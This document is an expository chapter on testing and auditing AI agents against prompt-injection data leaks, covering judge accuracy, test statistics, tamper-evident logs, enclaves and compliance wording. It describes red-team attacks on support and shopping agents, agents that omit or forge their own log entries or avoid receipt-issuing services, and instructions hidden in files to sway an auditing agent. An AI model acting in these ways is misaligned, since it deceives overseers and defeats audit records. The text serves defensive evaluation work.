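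Test results also depend on the choice of judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 combinations of model and judging method on 931 runs by agents operating phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. In the hardest cases, one model tended to fail good runs and another to pass bad ones, so changing the judge could raise or lower the measured success rate. The human labels were also imperfect, as pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences.

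Judges need to see the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs of medical agents by introducing one error into copies of correct runs, then gave them to six judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full trajectory, they wrongly flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs and were much better at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Even a 6% rate would produce about 18 false alarms in the support company's 300 attempts. Ghafouri found that judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full medical record together detected 97% of the artificial errors. The detection rate for natural errors may differ.

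The results most relevant to the support company are less encouraging. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 trajectories, some of which tested whether the judges could recognise unsafe movement of data between services. The four conventional LLM judges detected between 10.6% and 51.2% of the unsafe cases. JEV, a model that returns short decisions in a fixed format, detected 69.1%, but nearly half of its alarms were false. The judge that detected only 10.6% had the highest accuracy, 92.9%, because most trajectories were safe, so a vendor could truthfully advertise high accuracy for a judge that misses almost nine in ten leaks. That judge also returned a valid verdict for only about two-thirds of the trajectories.

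Judges can also distort comparisons between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. The support company should therefore recheck its judge when it changes the agent's model, because the judge may misclassify replies that the new model phrases differently.

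### Panels of judges

Evaluators sometimes ask several models to vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works poorly if the models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that people had already labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The design effect for nine votes is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.1, so the nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

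The panel of nine model judges was correct on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, because the three most similar pairs came from different families.

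Kohli's items asked whether one sentence followed from another, and a further test asked which of two responses was better. Other studies found similar results, also on tasks other than judging agent runs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided 3.51 effective votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations that labelled products provided about 2.6. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel can still be worth using, but the company should not treat nine matching verdicts as nine independent confirmations.

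Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their mathematical model, one auditor that shares no components with the agent can be better than any number of auditors built on the agent's own model. The result is theoretical, but it suggests the support company would gain more from adding a text search and a human reader than from adding a tenth language model.

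### Testing every week

Repeating a test creates more chances for error. Suppose the company checks every week whether its agent has got worse, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 52 independent tests of an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 93%. The company should expect two or three false alarms a year.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each weekly test would then use a threshold of 5% / 52, or about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. But the company would also miss more real deterioration.

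Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It uses each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had really changed. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Ghafouri used this method for four planned comparisons. It would suit the support company's comparison of an old and a new model on all 24 attack combinations at once. It suits weekly tests less well because the evaluator needs all the results before ranking them.

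Repeated tests can also produce false passes, which are more dangerous in governance evidence. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-attempt test. If the company ran ten such tests, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. The company could publish the clean test and leave out the other nine. Readers would need to know how many tests the company had run, including those it stopped early.

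A sequential test lets the company examine the results after every attempt without increasing the risk of a false pass. One version is based on a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It uses a score to compare how well two possible disclosure rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, explain the results. The score starts at 1. Each clean attempt multiplies it by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and each disclosure divides it by ten. The company passes the agent if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the company continues testing.

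With no disclosures, the company would need 332 attempts, compared with 299 in a test of fixed length. After one disclosure, it could continue and pass at 587 attempts, whereas in a fixed test it may not add attempts because it dislikes the result. The sequential test still assumes independent attempts and an unchanged agent, so the company would have to reset the score to 1 after installing a new model.

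### What more attempts cannot repair

All these calculations treat the company's tickets as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but the company's testers chose them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack success rate as an estimate for a particular distribution of attacks. They distinguish sampling error from systematic mismeasurement, and running more attempts reduces only the sampling error.

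Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, show how much the choice of attacks can affect the measured success rate. They asked 71 people to attack a shopping agent both with and without help from AI. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Both figures depend on which attacks people tried, so neither is the agent's true rate. The AI's suggestions also influenced the attacks participants tried later, so the assisted tests had their own bias.

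The support company cannot know how many future attackers will use methods that its testers missed. Suppose 5% of next year's hostile tickets use a new technique that succeeds half the time. The agent would disclose data in at least 2.5% of hostile tickets, even if it had resisted the 30 known types of attack in a million tests.

Some test cases may not be attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another study. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy in one case, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The support company's test could also include attacks that can never succeed. If 100 of its 300 tickets asked for data about customers missing from the test database, only 200 would count, and the upper limit would rise to about 1.5%.

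The company can make its sample more informative by choosing attacks at random from a documented catalogue. The confidence limit would then apply to that catalogue, and outsiders could see what it left out. Testers who have not seen the catalogue could look for attacks that belong in it. But real attackers look for an attack that works and repeat it, rather than choosing at random. If one attack in 200 always succeeds and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 0.5%, well within the company's criterion, but an attacker who finds that one attack can succeed every time.

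## Records that an outsider can check

The support company reports no disclosures in 300 attack attempts. A customer who doubts this needs to know which agent ran, which attacks it faced and how the company scored them. With a record of these details, someone else could repeat the test or point out where it went wrong.

### What a test record contains

The table shows a short record of a fictional test that the support company ran on 14 September 2026.

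| Item | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | Fewer than 1% of attack attempts cause a disclosure, at 95% confidence; dated 7 September | Whether the company set the limit before it saw the results |
| System | Support agent 3.2; the vendor's full model identifier; system prompt 41 | Whether customers use the version that the company tested |
| Configuration | Email filter on; temperature 0.2; at most 20 steps; copy of the agent's memory from 11 September | Whether test conditions matched real use |
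| Tools and permissions | Lookup of the verified customer's record; old-ticket search; email to any address | Whether the agent could have caused the harm at all |
| Test set | Attack catalogue 6, with 30 types and ten variants of each | How varied the attacks were |
| Random seed | 20917, for the choice and order of variants | Whether the company picked easy variants by hand |
| Trajectories | 304 files, one for each run started | What the agent retrieved and sent |
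| Scoring | Text search for invented personal data; LLM judge 2.1 with grading prompt 5; staff read every flagged run | Whether the same runs get the same verdicts again |
| Exclusions | Four runs in which the database timed out; the company replaced each with a new run | Whether those runs contained a failure |
| Results | No disclosures in 300 attempts; in six, the old-ticket search returned another customer's ticket | The upper limit on the disclosure rate |
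| Other tests of this version | One, which the company stopped after 40 attempts because of a mail server fault | Whether the company reported only its best result |
| Later fixes | Correction to the old-ticket search on 16 September (version 3.2.1); the six runs passed when repeated | Whether the fix works |

A sceptical reader could use this record against the company. The attempts cover only 30 types of attack, so the upper limit is probably higher than the 0.99% that independent attempts would give. The result is also for version 3.2, but customers now use 3.2.1.

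A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The same seed reproduces the same selection of attacks, but a rented model may answer them differently, so an outsider should expect a similar failure rate, not identical replies. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test. The trajectories then matter more, because an outsider can still rescore them.

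Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the decision rule, the records needed, and who writes each record. The records must also be obtainable. An auditor can then find that the evidence supports the claim or contradicts it, or that the claim is undecidable.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The firm's agent sent one such email after a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim that all emails followed the policy. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so no one can determine whether that email followed the policy. The support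 company should likewise not count a run with a missing trajectory as a pass.

### Who writes the log

The harness or another part of the operator's infrastructure usually writes an agent's log. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that a compromised or faulty agent can omit, change or invent entries about itself, and that an operator can rewrite entries before anyone else reads them. The log can also be wrong without bad intent, since a bug that makes the support agent send an email twice could also make it log the email only once.

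A second record from a system outside the agent's control can reveal such errors. In Zhao's example, every external email passes through a mail gateway that keeps its own log, and the auditor compares the two logs. An email that appears only in the gateway's log suggests the agent failed to record it. One that appears only in the agent's log may have failed to send, or the agent may have invented it. This comparison protects against a faulty agent, but not against a dishonest company that controls both logs.

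Figuera therefore proposes that the outside service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. If the support agent used an outside email provider, the company's staff could not forge the provider's receipts. The receipts contain only fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, so anyone checking them also needs the original data.

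Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have little reason to issue receipts.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let users change or delete old ones. An administrator may be able to bypass this rule, so developers add a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates the hash of each entry from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

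*h*<sub>i</sub> = hash(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *i*, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

If someone changes entry 57 in the support company's log, the entry's content no longer matches its stored hash. If the person also replaces that hash, entry 58 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Software can recalculate the hashes from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change entry 57 and recalculate every later hash. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log cut from 300 entries to 250 looks like one that only ever had 250. To detect either change, somebody else must hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the support company sent both to an outside auditor every night, it could not later remove a failed test from the log without the auditor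 noticing. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator of any append-only log that the operator alone runs.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The company can still sign a false record, but it would then find it hard to deny responsibility for that record.

An independent timestamp shows that data existed by a certain time. The company sends a hash of the data to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. If the company timestamps its 1% limit, attack catalogue and scoring rule before the first run, it cannot change them unnoticed after seeing the results. But it could still timestamp ten test plans and show customers only the one that went well.

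None of these methods shows that every event reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines several of them, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how an intact record can mislead. A provider of verification services monitored 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 because its readings might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the tool's size limit. The hash of such a reading would be correct, and anyone could sign it, but it would cover only part of the content.

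Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. The support company's record follows this advice by listing all 304 runs and explaining the four exclusions.

### Tests inside trusted hardware

A signed log could still describe a test that never took place. Trusted hardware can help. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the program's data while it runs. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an outsider can also obtain cryptographic proof, called remote attestation, that specific, unmodified code is running in the enclave.

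*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when its developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement linking the two. After both parties check this statement, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs this result together with hashes of the model, code and data, and the signed record goes into a public log. If the developer later runs the model in an enclave too, users can verify that their answers come from the model that the auditor tested.

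The signature shows that a particular test produced a particular result on a particular model, provided the hardware is secure. Users have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The signature also does not show whether the test is good. An enclave would produce an equally valid signature for a test made up of 300 copies of one weak attack, and users could not discover this themselves because the test data stays secret.

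The prototype was also slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama 3.1 model, compressed to fit into the enclave. It was about 110 times slower than the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The benchmarks did not test an agent with tools. If the support company rents its model from a vendor, an enclave on the company's machines could attest to the harness but not to the model, which runs on the vendor's machines.

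*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an auditing agent in the enclave to answer questions that need judgement. A customer of the support company could ask whether its code verifies a sender's identity before opening a record. The auditing agent would read the private code but could answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Before the audit, the company fixes the content of its files by supplying a hash of each one. The company and the auditing agent then both sign a hash chain of their exchanges. An answer with four possible values reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session, too little to reveal a 256-bit secret key.

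Rowstron tried the method on the code behind 21 published papers. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the results. When he gave the system randomly chosen wrong papers, it correctly answered no all 42 times. Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete, so changing the paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 did change. The auditing agent may therefore answer differently if asked again, even when its first answer was signed.

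The trial only emulated the trusted hardware, and the auditing agent sent material from the files to an outside model provider. A dishonest company could also hide instructions to the auditing agent in its files. The signed chain would preserve evidence of the attempt, but only the company could decrypt the full report, so outsiders might discover the deception only in a legal dispute.

### Evidence that software can read

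An auditor can't closely read thousands of test records. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed for cybersecurity, gives controls and results a fixed structure that software can process. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado et al., 2026) describes OSCAL's six models, which the table applies to the support company.

| OSCAL model | What it holds | Possible content at the support company |
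|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | Rules on access, personal data and logging |
| Profile | The controls that apply in one context | The rules for the support agent |
| Component definition | How a system or tool implements controls | The permission check and email filter |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | 300 attack attempts before each release, with a 1% limit |
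| Assessment results | Outcomes, values and times | No disclosures; upper limit of 0.99% |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs for failed controls | The correction to the old-ticket search |

With these files, an auditor's software could compare every value with its threshold, list controls without a result, and find failures with no planned repair. It could also compare two versions of an agent, or agents from two suppliers that use the same controls. This would give the auditor more time to question the controls themselves.

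Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties to adapt OSCAL to AI, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and the risk behind the control. Their software writes the OSCAL files while a model trains. In a test on a credit-scoring system, a fairness ratio for age was 0.286, but the policy required more than 0.50. The software recorded the failure, created a risk entry and opened a repair item. The test did not measure whether auditors worked faster or found more errors. Cilla Ugarte works for Venturalítica, the company behind the software.

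The resulting files met NIST's official specification for the format, but this check covers only their structure. The reported fairness ratio for gender was 0.818, just above the required 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women. Their ratio is 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different data, but a structural check would accept either. An auditor needs access to the underlying data to find out which is right.

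### People who audit with AI agents

AI agents can also help write the evidence. The study by Park and colleagues, in which AI assistance helped people attack a shopping agent, also examined the resulting records. In February 2026, 71 students from one university course had 12 minutes to attack the agent with assistance and 12 minutes without, and about half started with each condition. One AI agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted reports. The researchers later showed the records to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and interviewed them.

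The students rarely changed the AI's work, submitting 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 turns, and the students chose the same category of failure in 96% of those cases. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so someone who relied on the flags would get a very different impression of the shopping agent. The students rated 43% of turns high or critical in severity with assistance, compared with 14% without it. No independent expert judged the conversations, so the rise in attack success may partly reflect the AI's influence on the students' verdicts.

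The practitioners wanted to see what the students had tested as well as what had failed, and to repeat successful attacks after a fix. They also asked how up to date the AI's attack methods were and how far they could trust its judgements. Park and colleagues conclude that organisations must record the versions of their auditing agents and prompts and evaluate them regularly. Otherwise, a drop in failures could reflect a change in the auditing tool rather than a safer product. The record should also distinguish what the AI wrote from what a person accepted or changed.

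The sample was small and specialised, but this advice does not depend on how often people accept an AI's draft. Another reason to follow it is that the study's auditing agents and shopping agent all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have missed the same problems.

### What to disclose and to whom

A fully public record would be easiest to check, but publishing it could spoil the test. Developers could train models on the 300 tickets, deliberately or by accident, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The support company could instead publish a hash of its attack catalogue and a few sample tickets, and give an auditor the full catalogue in confidence. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that this was the catalogue fixed before the test. Customers would still have to rely on the auditor's opinion of the attacks.

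Test trajectories can use invented customers, but records of real use contain personal data. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and lets the owner disclose events individually, so an auditor could examine one suspicious email without reading the rest. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes and the decisions to allow or refuse each action. An outsider can still verify the chain, but can no longer judge whether an erased email contained somebody else's address. A company with a legal duty to keep logs therefore needs to decide in advance how long to keep the content as well as the hashes.

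Hashes can reveal personal data too. Anyone who suspects that an entry contains a particular phone number can calculate the number's hash and compare it with the hash in the record. Adding a long, secret random value to the data before calculating the hash prevents this.

Details of unrepaired faults can help attackers. Between 14 and 16 September, attackers could have learned what to try from a public report that the old-ticket search returned other customers' tickets. The company could give the details to its auditor immediately, warn business customers that a serious fault exists, and publish the rest after the repair. It should also set a deadline for publication, because it could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide the fault indefinitely. If the company records the finding and obtains a timestamp for it on the same day, outsiders can later work out how long it left the fault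 open.

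## From test results to a compliance statement

The support company has a record of what happened in 300 attack attempts. A compliance statement is a claim about attempts that nobody has observed, on the agent that customers use now. The company has to explain why the record supports that claim and word the statement so that it claims no more than the record supports.

### Claim, argument and evidence

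An assurance case sets out this explanation in three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "fewer than 1% of attack attempts cause a disclosure". The evidence is the records that bear on the claim. The argument explains why those records make the claim believable. According to the Quantum Communications Hub (2024), a UK research programme, the NCSC adapted this method from safety assurance for cybersecurity and calls the result Principles Based Assurance. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023) describes the approach as preparation for security decisions based on explicit arguments about a product's goals.

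NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) begins with principles that describe an ideal product, then divides each into claims that a vendor can easily support with evidence. One principle is that the vendor has a clear process for testing software before distribution. Its three claims are that a test plan covers all requirements and third-party components, that the tests run automatically wherever possible, and that the vendor addresses the defects it finds. A diagram called a claims tree connects each claim to its principle, so a reader can work out what missing evidence puts at risk.

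Dividing a principle into claims means arguing that those claims cover the principle, and that argument can be wrong. If a vendor planned only easy tests, it would find few defects and could truthfully say it had addressed them all.

At the support company, the top claim would be the requirement that the agent discloses a customer's personal data only to that customer. Three narrower claims could support it: the database returns only the verified customer's records, fewer than 1% of attack attempts cause a disclosure, and the agent rarely leaks data when it handles ordinary tickets. The 300 attempts are evidence mainly for the second claim. Evidence for the first must come from direct calls to the database, and evidence for the third from a random sample of real trajectories.

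*Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* (Duncan A) explains that assessors gather evidence both for and against a claim. The support company could search its complaints and live logs for disclosures. If it found several among a few dozen hostile tickets, it would need a very good explanation for its clean test result.

### The premises behind the claim

Four premises connect the attack test to the claim about the agent in use:

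| Premise | What could support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric represents the requirement | The company counts disclosures through every tool, including descriptions without names | The scorer misses a kind of disclosure |
| The tested system is the deployed one | The model, prompt, tools, permissions and filter match the live settings | The test used version 3.2, but customers use 3.2.1 |
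| The tests cover the relevant risks | The attack catalogue includes every route in the threat model | Hostile text can arrive through a route that nobody listed |
| Nothing important has changed since the test | Change records and daily test tickets show no difference | The vendor has altered the model without notice |

The claim depends on all four premises. If the company were 90% sure of each one, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all of them held. The 95% confidence in the error limit does not include this doubt, because it is calculated as if the premises were true.

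The second premise failed when the company released version 3.2.1. The six runs it repeated are good evidence that its fix to the old-ticket search works in those cases, but they do not show that the fix left the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

The fourth premise fails in an example from SC Media, in which a company tests whether a document-search system respects users' access rights, then adds three document collections and two outside connections over six months without retesting.

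### What each form of statement commits its author to

The same test can lead to several kinds of statement. Some come from auditing, where small differences in wording reflect large differences in the work done.

| Form | Example | What the author commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "We observed no disclosures in 300 attempts on version 3.2." | The test took place as described and the count is correct |
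| "No exceptions noted" | "We checked 25 permission changes for prior approval. No exceptions noted." | The auditor checked this sample and found no deviation |
| Effective operation over a period | "The email filter operated effectively from 1 July to 30 September." | Evidence from the whole period supports the conclusion, and any failures were too minor to defeat the filter's purpose |
| Conformity with a standard | "Our AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." | The organisation meets every applicable requirement within the stated scope |
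| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests the company's statement is materially wrong." | The reviewer did enough work to make a meaningful but restricted conclusion |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." | The reviewer did enough work to make a wrong opinion unlikely |

"No exceptions noted" is a finding about the sample tested, not about the control as a whole. If 5% of all permission changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 28% chance of containing no unapproved changes. Readers therefore need to know the sample size, and also the test procedure, because a signed form alone is weak evidence of a real review.

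A statement about a period needs evidence from throughout that period. The support company's attack test took place on one day, so it cannot show by itself that the email filter worked from July to September. The company would also need samples of outgoing mail from different weeks and a record of any time the filter was off. If the filter was off for two days in August, the company should disclose this and either explain why the conclusion still holds or exclude those days.

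Conformity depends on what the standard requires. A company can conform to a management standard while its agent leaks data, as the earlier example of ISO/IEC 42001 showed. ETSI's conformity status likewise depends on the requirements and thresholds that the provider has compiled.

An error is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decision. Limited and reasonable assurance describe how much work a reviewer did and how firm the conclusion is. For limited assurance, a reviewer might interview the testers and compare the company's summary with its logs. Reasonable assurance would probably also involve rescoring trajectories and repeating some of the attacks.

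Neither term describes how safe the agent is. If the company stated that 20% of attacks succeed, a reviewer could give reasonable assurance that the figure was correct. Reasonable assurance also has no fixed percentage, so it is not the same as the 95% confidence of a statistical limit.

Duncan A describes the output of the NCSC's method as a statement of risk instead of a statement of compliance. If the evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessors report a risk that the product has not been shown to manage, and the product's users then have to manage that risk. A statement of risk is harder to use in marketing, but it gives a buyer more to act on than a verdict of compliance.

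### Writing the support agent's statement

Suppose the company's sales team wants to say "The agent is secure against data leaks" after the September test. This sentence doesn't specify the version, period or type of attack. "Secure" suggests that leaks cannot happen, which no number of clean attempts could show. The sentence could also be read to include leaks caused by a stolen database or a careless employee, which the test didn't cover. "The agent passed 300 security tests" is accurate but would probably give customers the same impression.

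The September result does not even show that the company met its own criterion. The 300 attempts covered only 30 types of attack, and the upper limit was 2.8% at the assumed correlation of 0.2. The company could publish the result as a measurement of version 3.2, but it needs another test before it can claim a rate below 1%.

On 28 September, it therefore tests version 3.2.1 with 105 types of attack and ten variants of each. None of the 1,050 attempts causes a disclosure that the scorers can find. After an allowance for similar attacks and missed disclosures, the upper limit is 0.99%. The company can now write:

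> On 28 September 2026, we made 1,050 attempts to obtain another customer's personal data from version 3.2.1 of our support agent. We used invented customers and a copy of the live configuration, with the email filter on. The attempts included 105 types of attack through new tickets, old tickets, attachments and help articles. We found no disclosures. We estimate, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attempts of these types would cause one. The estimate assumes that variants of the same type have a correlation of 0.2 and that our scoring finds 80% of disclosures. This statement covers English-language tickets. We did not test other languages, attacks spread over several tickets, or attempts to trick staff into approving a reply. The agent will send a customer's data to anyone who controls that customer's email account, and we have accepted this risk. The statement is valid until 27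 December 2026. It expires earlier if we change the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory or email filter, add a source of documents, or learn of a relevant new attack. Our auditor holds the attack catalogue and all trajectories.

The words "of these types" matter most because they restrict the estimate to the types in the catalogue. The statement also includes its weakest assumption, that the correlation is 0.2. If the correlation were 0.3, the upper limit would be about 1.3% and the company would not meet its criterion. A customer who doubts the assumption can ask how the company chose 0.2.

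The company will also want a shorter version, which should keep the word "attempts" and link to the full statement. The company estimated a success rate only for attempts, so it would be wrong to write "In September 2026, we estimated that fewer than 1% of the attack types we tested would succeed against version 3.2.1", which gives a rate for types of attack.

Readers can also overstate alarming test results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated corporate network with strong security controls. Both models broke into the network in every completed run. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that this did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The test used models without their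 cyber safeguards and a network that did not perfectly replicate a live one. Haigh still used the result to urge organisations to improve their defences, a precaution it can justify without proving the broader claim.

### An assessment of an agent gateway

In November 2026, the UK company FIOR announced an independent assessment of its AI Gateway, which checks an agent's identity and permissions before allowing an action. According to Biometric Update, the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims using the NCSC's method. Assessors can grade a claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. In its report, NCC Group graded no claims as unmet or resting on an assumption. It graded one as in doubt because FIOR had not satisfied the assessors that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product.

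The assessment behind "72 claims, none unmet" tested whether the gateway can protect itself against attacks from public networks. A buyer could easily read the result as evidence that the gateway also stops misbehaving agents, but the NCSC excludes how well a product performs its intended function, even when that function is security. A gateway could resist every attempt to break into it and still approve a harmful query from a hijacked support agent. To check whether it blocks such queries, the support company could connect the gateway to a test environment and replace the model with a script that asks for Ben's record during Anna's session.

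The number 72 is also hard to interpret because the claims differ greatly in importance. The NCSC's 2025 list includes requirements to define the format of logging data and to make users enter credentials before they reach any data, and a count gives both the same weight. The evidence can come from documents, interviews or test results, so some claims marked "met" may have stronger support than others.

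Details in the report can matter more than the grades. FIOR claims that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but Biometric Update found that NCC Group's report documents outbound connections to a control system that FIOR hosts. The report doesn't specify what data these connections carry. They may be harmless, but a customer who relied on the headline result would not know to ask about them.

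The findings apply only to version 26.2. The report is dated 9 November, three days before FIOR released that version, so a careful buyer might ask for confirmation that the assessed and released software were identical. Later versions require reassessment. FIOR's founder said the assessment process took under six months, and even a few months would be a long wait for every update. Reassessment may be faster, because the NCSC lets vendors reuse evidence about their development and maintenance practices.

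The assessment is not a certification, and the NCSC did not carry it out. GRC Solutions, another approved test facility, says customers receive a report of weaknesses instead of a certificate. The assessment gives buyers useful evidence about the gateway's own security, and publishing the doubt makes that evidence more credible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommends that customers check a provider's audit report or certificate for gaps relevant to their own use. The excluded function is the largest gap for a company that buys a gateway to control agents.

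### Mapping findings to frameworks

Many testing tools label their findings using public frameworks. These often include the OWASP lists, the functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The tool that Dheekonda and colleagues describe automatically labels every finding using all three and Google's Secure AI Framework. It also links each finding to the full conversation and exports reports for executives and compliance staff.

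If the tool labels the old-ticket search fault "ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse", the label correctly identifies the risk but does not show whether the company complies with anything, because OWASP's list names risks and sets no pass mark. The label would be the same if the search had failed in six runs, failed in all 300 or passed every time. Twenty passed tests with this label could also all use the same route, leaving other routes untested.

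SC Media criticises assessments that sort findings by type of attack instead of by control. An auditor who reads that an agent passed its prompt injection tests cannot tell whether anyone checked which documents the search tool returned. The support company could solve this by recording the control next to the label:

| Label | Control | Result on 14 September | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI03 | Customer filter in the old-ticket search | Failed in 6 of 300 attempts | Corrected on 16 September |
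| ASI02 | Email filter | No disclosures in 300 attempts | In use |
| ASI06 | Check on new entries in the agent's memory | Not tested | Test due in October |

Some projects automate more than the labels. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent governance platform that assigns a security framework to each of three NIST functions and uses a language model to translate regulations into rules that software can enforce. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the rules traceable and directly auditable. An auditor can read the code, but someone still has to check that it matches the law. For example, a rule that blocks every email containing a customer's name would run without errors, but it would also stop the support agent from greeting customers by name.

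The same platform can write an entry to a public ledger whenever an operator revises a policy or a serious incident occurs. Huang and colleagues state that these entries meet NIST's duties on accountability and support logging under Article 12 of the EU AI Act. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it imposes no duties. The entries could support Article 12 logging but would not satisfy it alone, since they would cover only some of the events that a high-risk system must log.

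Despite these problems, mappings are useful. A purchasing manager who cannot read a trajectory can still find every result about privilege abuse, compare two suppliers' evidence on it and ask an expert about the differences. One test can serve several customers who use different frameworks. Missing labels may be even more informative than the ones present. If a supplier has no results under ASI06, the manager knows to ask whether anyone has tested the agent's memory. Automatic labelling also saves specialists from sorting thousands of findings by hand. These benefits depend on a link from each label to the test and its result, because without one the manager can compare only how many categories each supplier has covered with labels.

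### Single scores and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A single score leaves out still more of the evidence. Suppose two agents each face 1,000 attacks. The first discloses one address in each of five runs and scores 99.5%. The second sends the complete customer list to an outsider once and scores 99.9%. A buyer who compared only the scores would choose the second. Averaging across categories can also hide a weak category. An agent that passes every test in nine categories but only 60% in the tenth still averages 96%.

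Severity ratings help if they measure harm. Dheekonda and colleagues' tool rates severity by combining the attack's category with a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the target complied. For personal data, a score of 0.9 or more counts as critical and 0.5 as medium. An attacker who asks for one address and gets it could therefore produce a critical finding, while one who asks for 10,000 addresses and gets half of them might produce only a medium one. Staff can correct such ratings in the tool, which records the change.

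The support company could instead set a limit for each category and list outcomes that block a release regardless of the other results, such as any disclosure of more than one customer's data.

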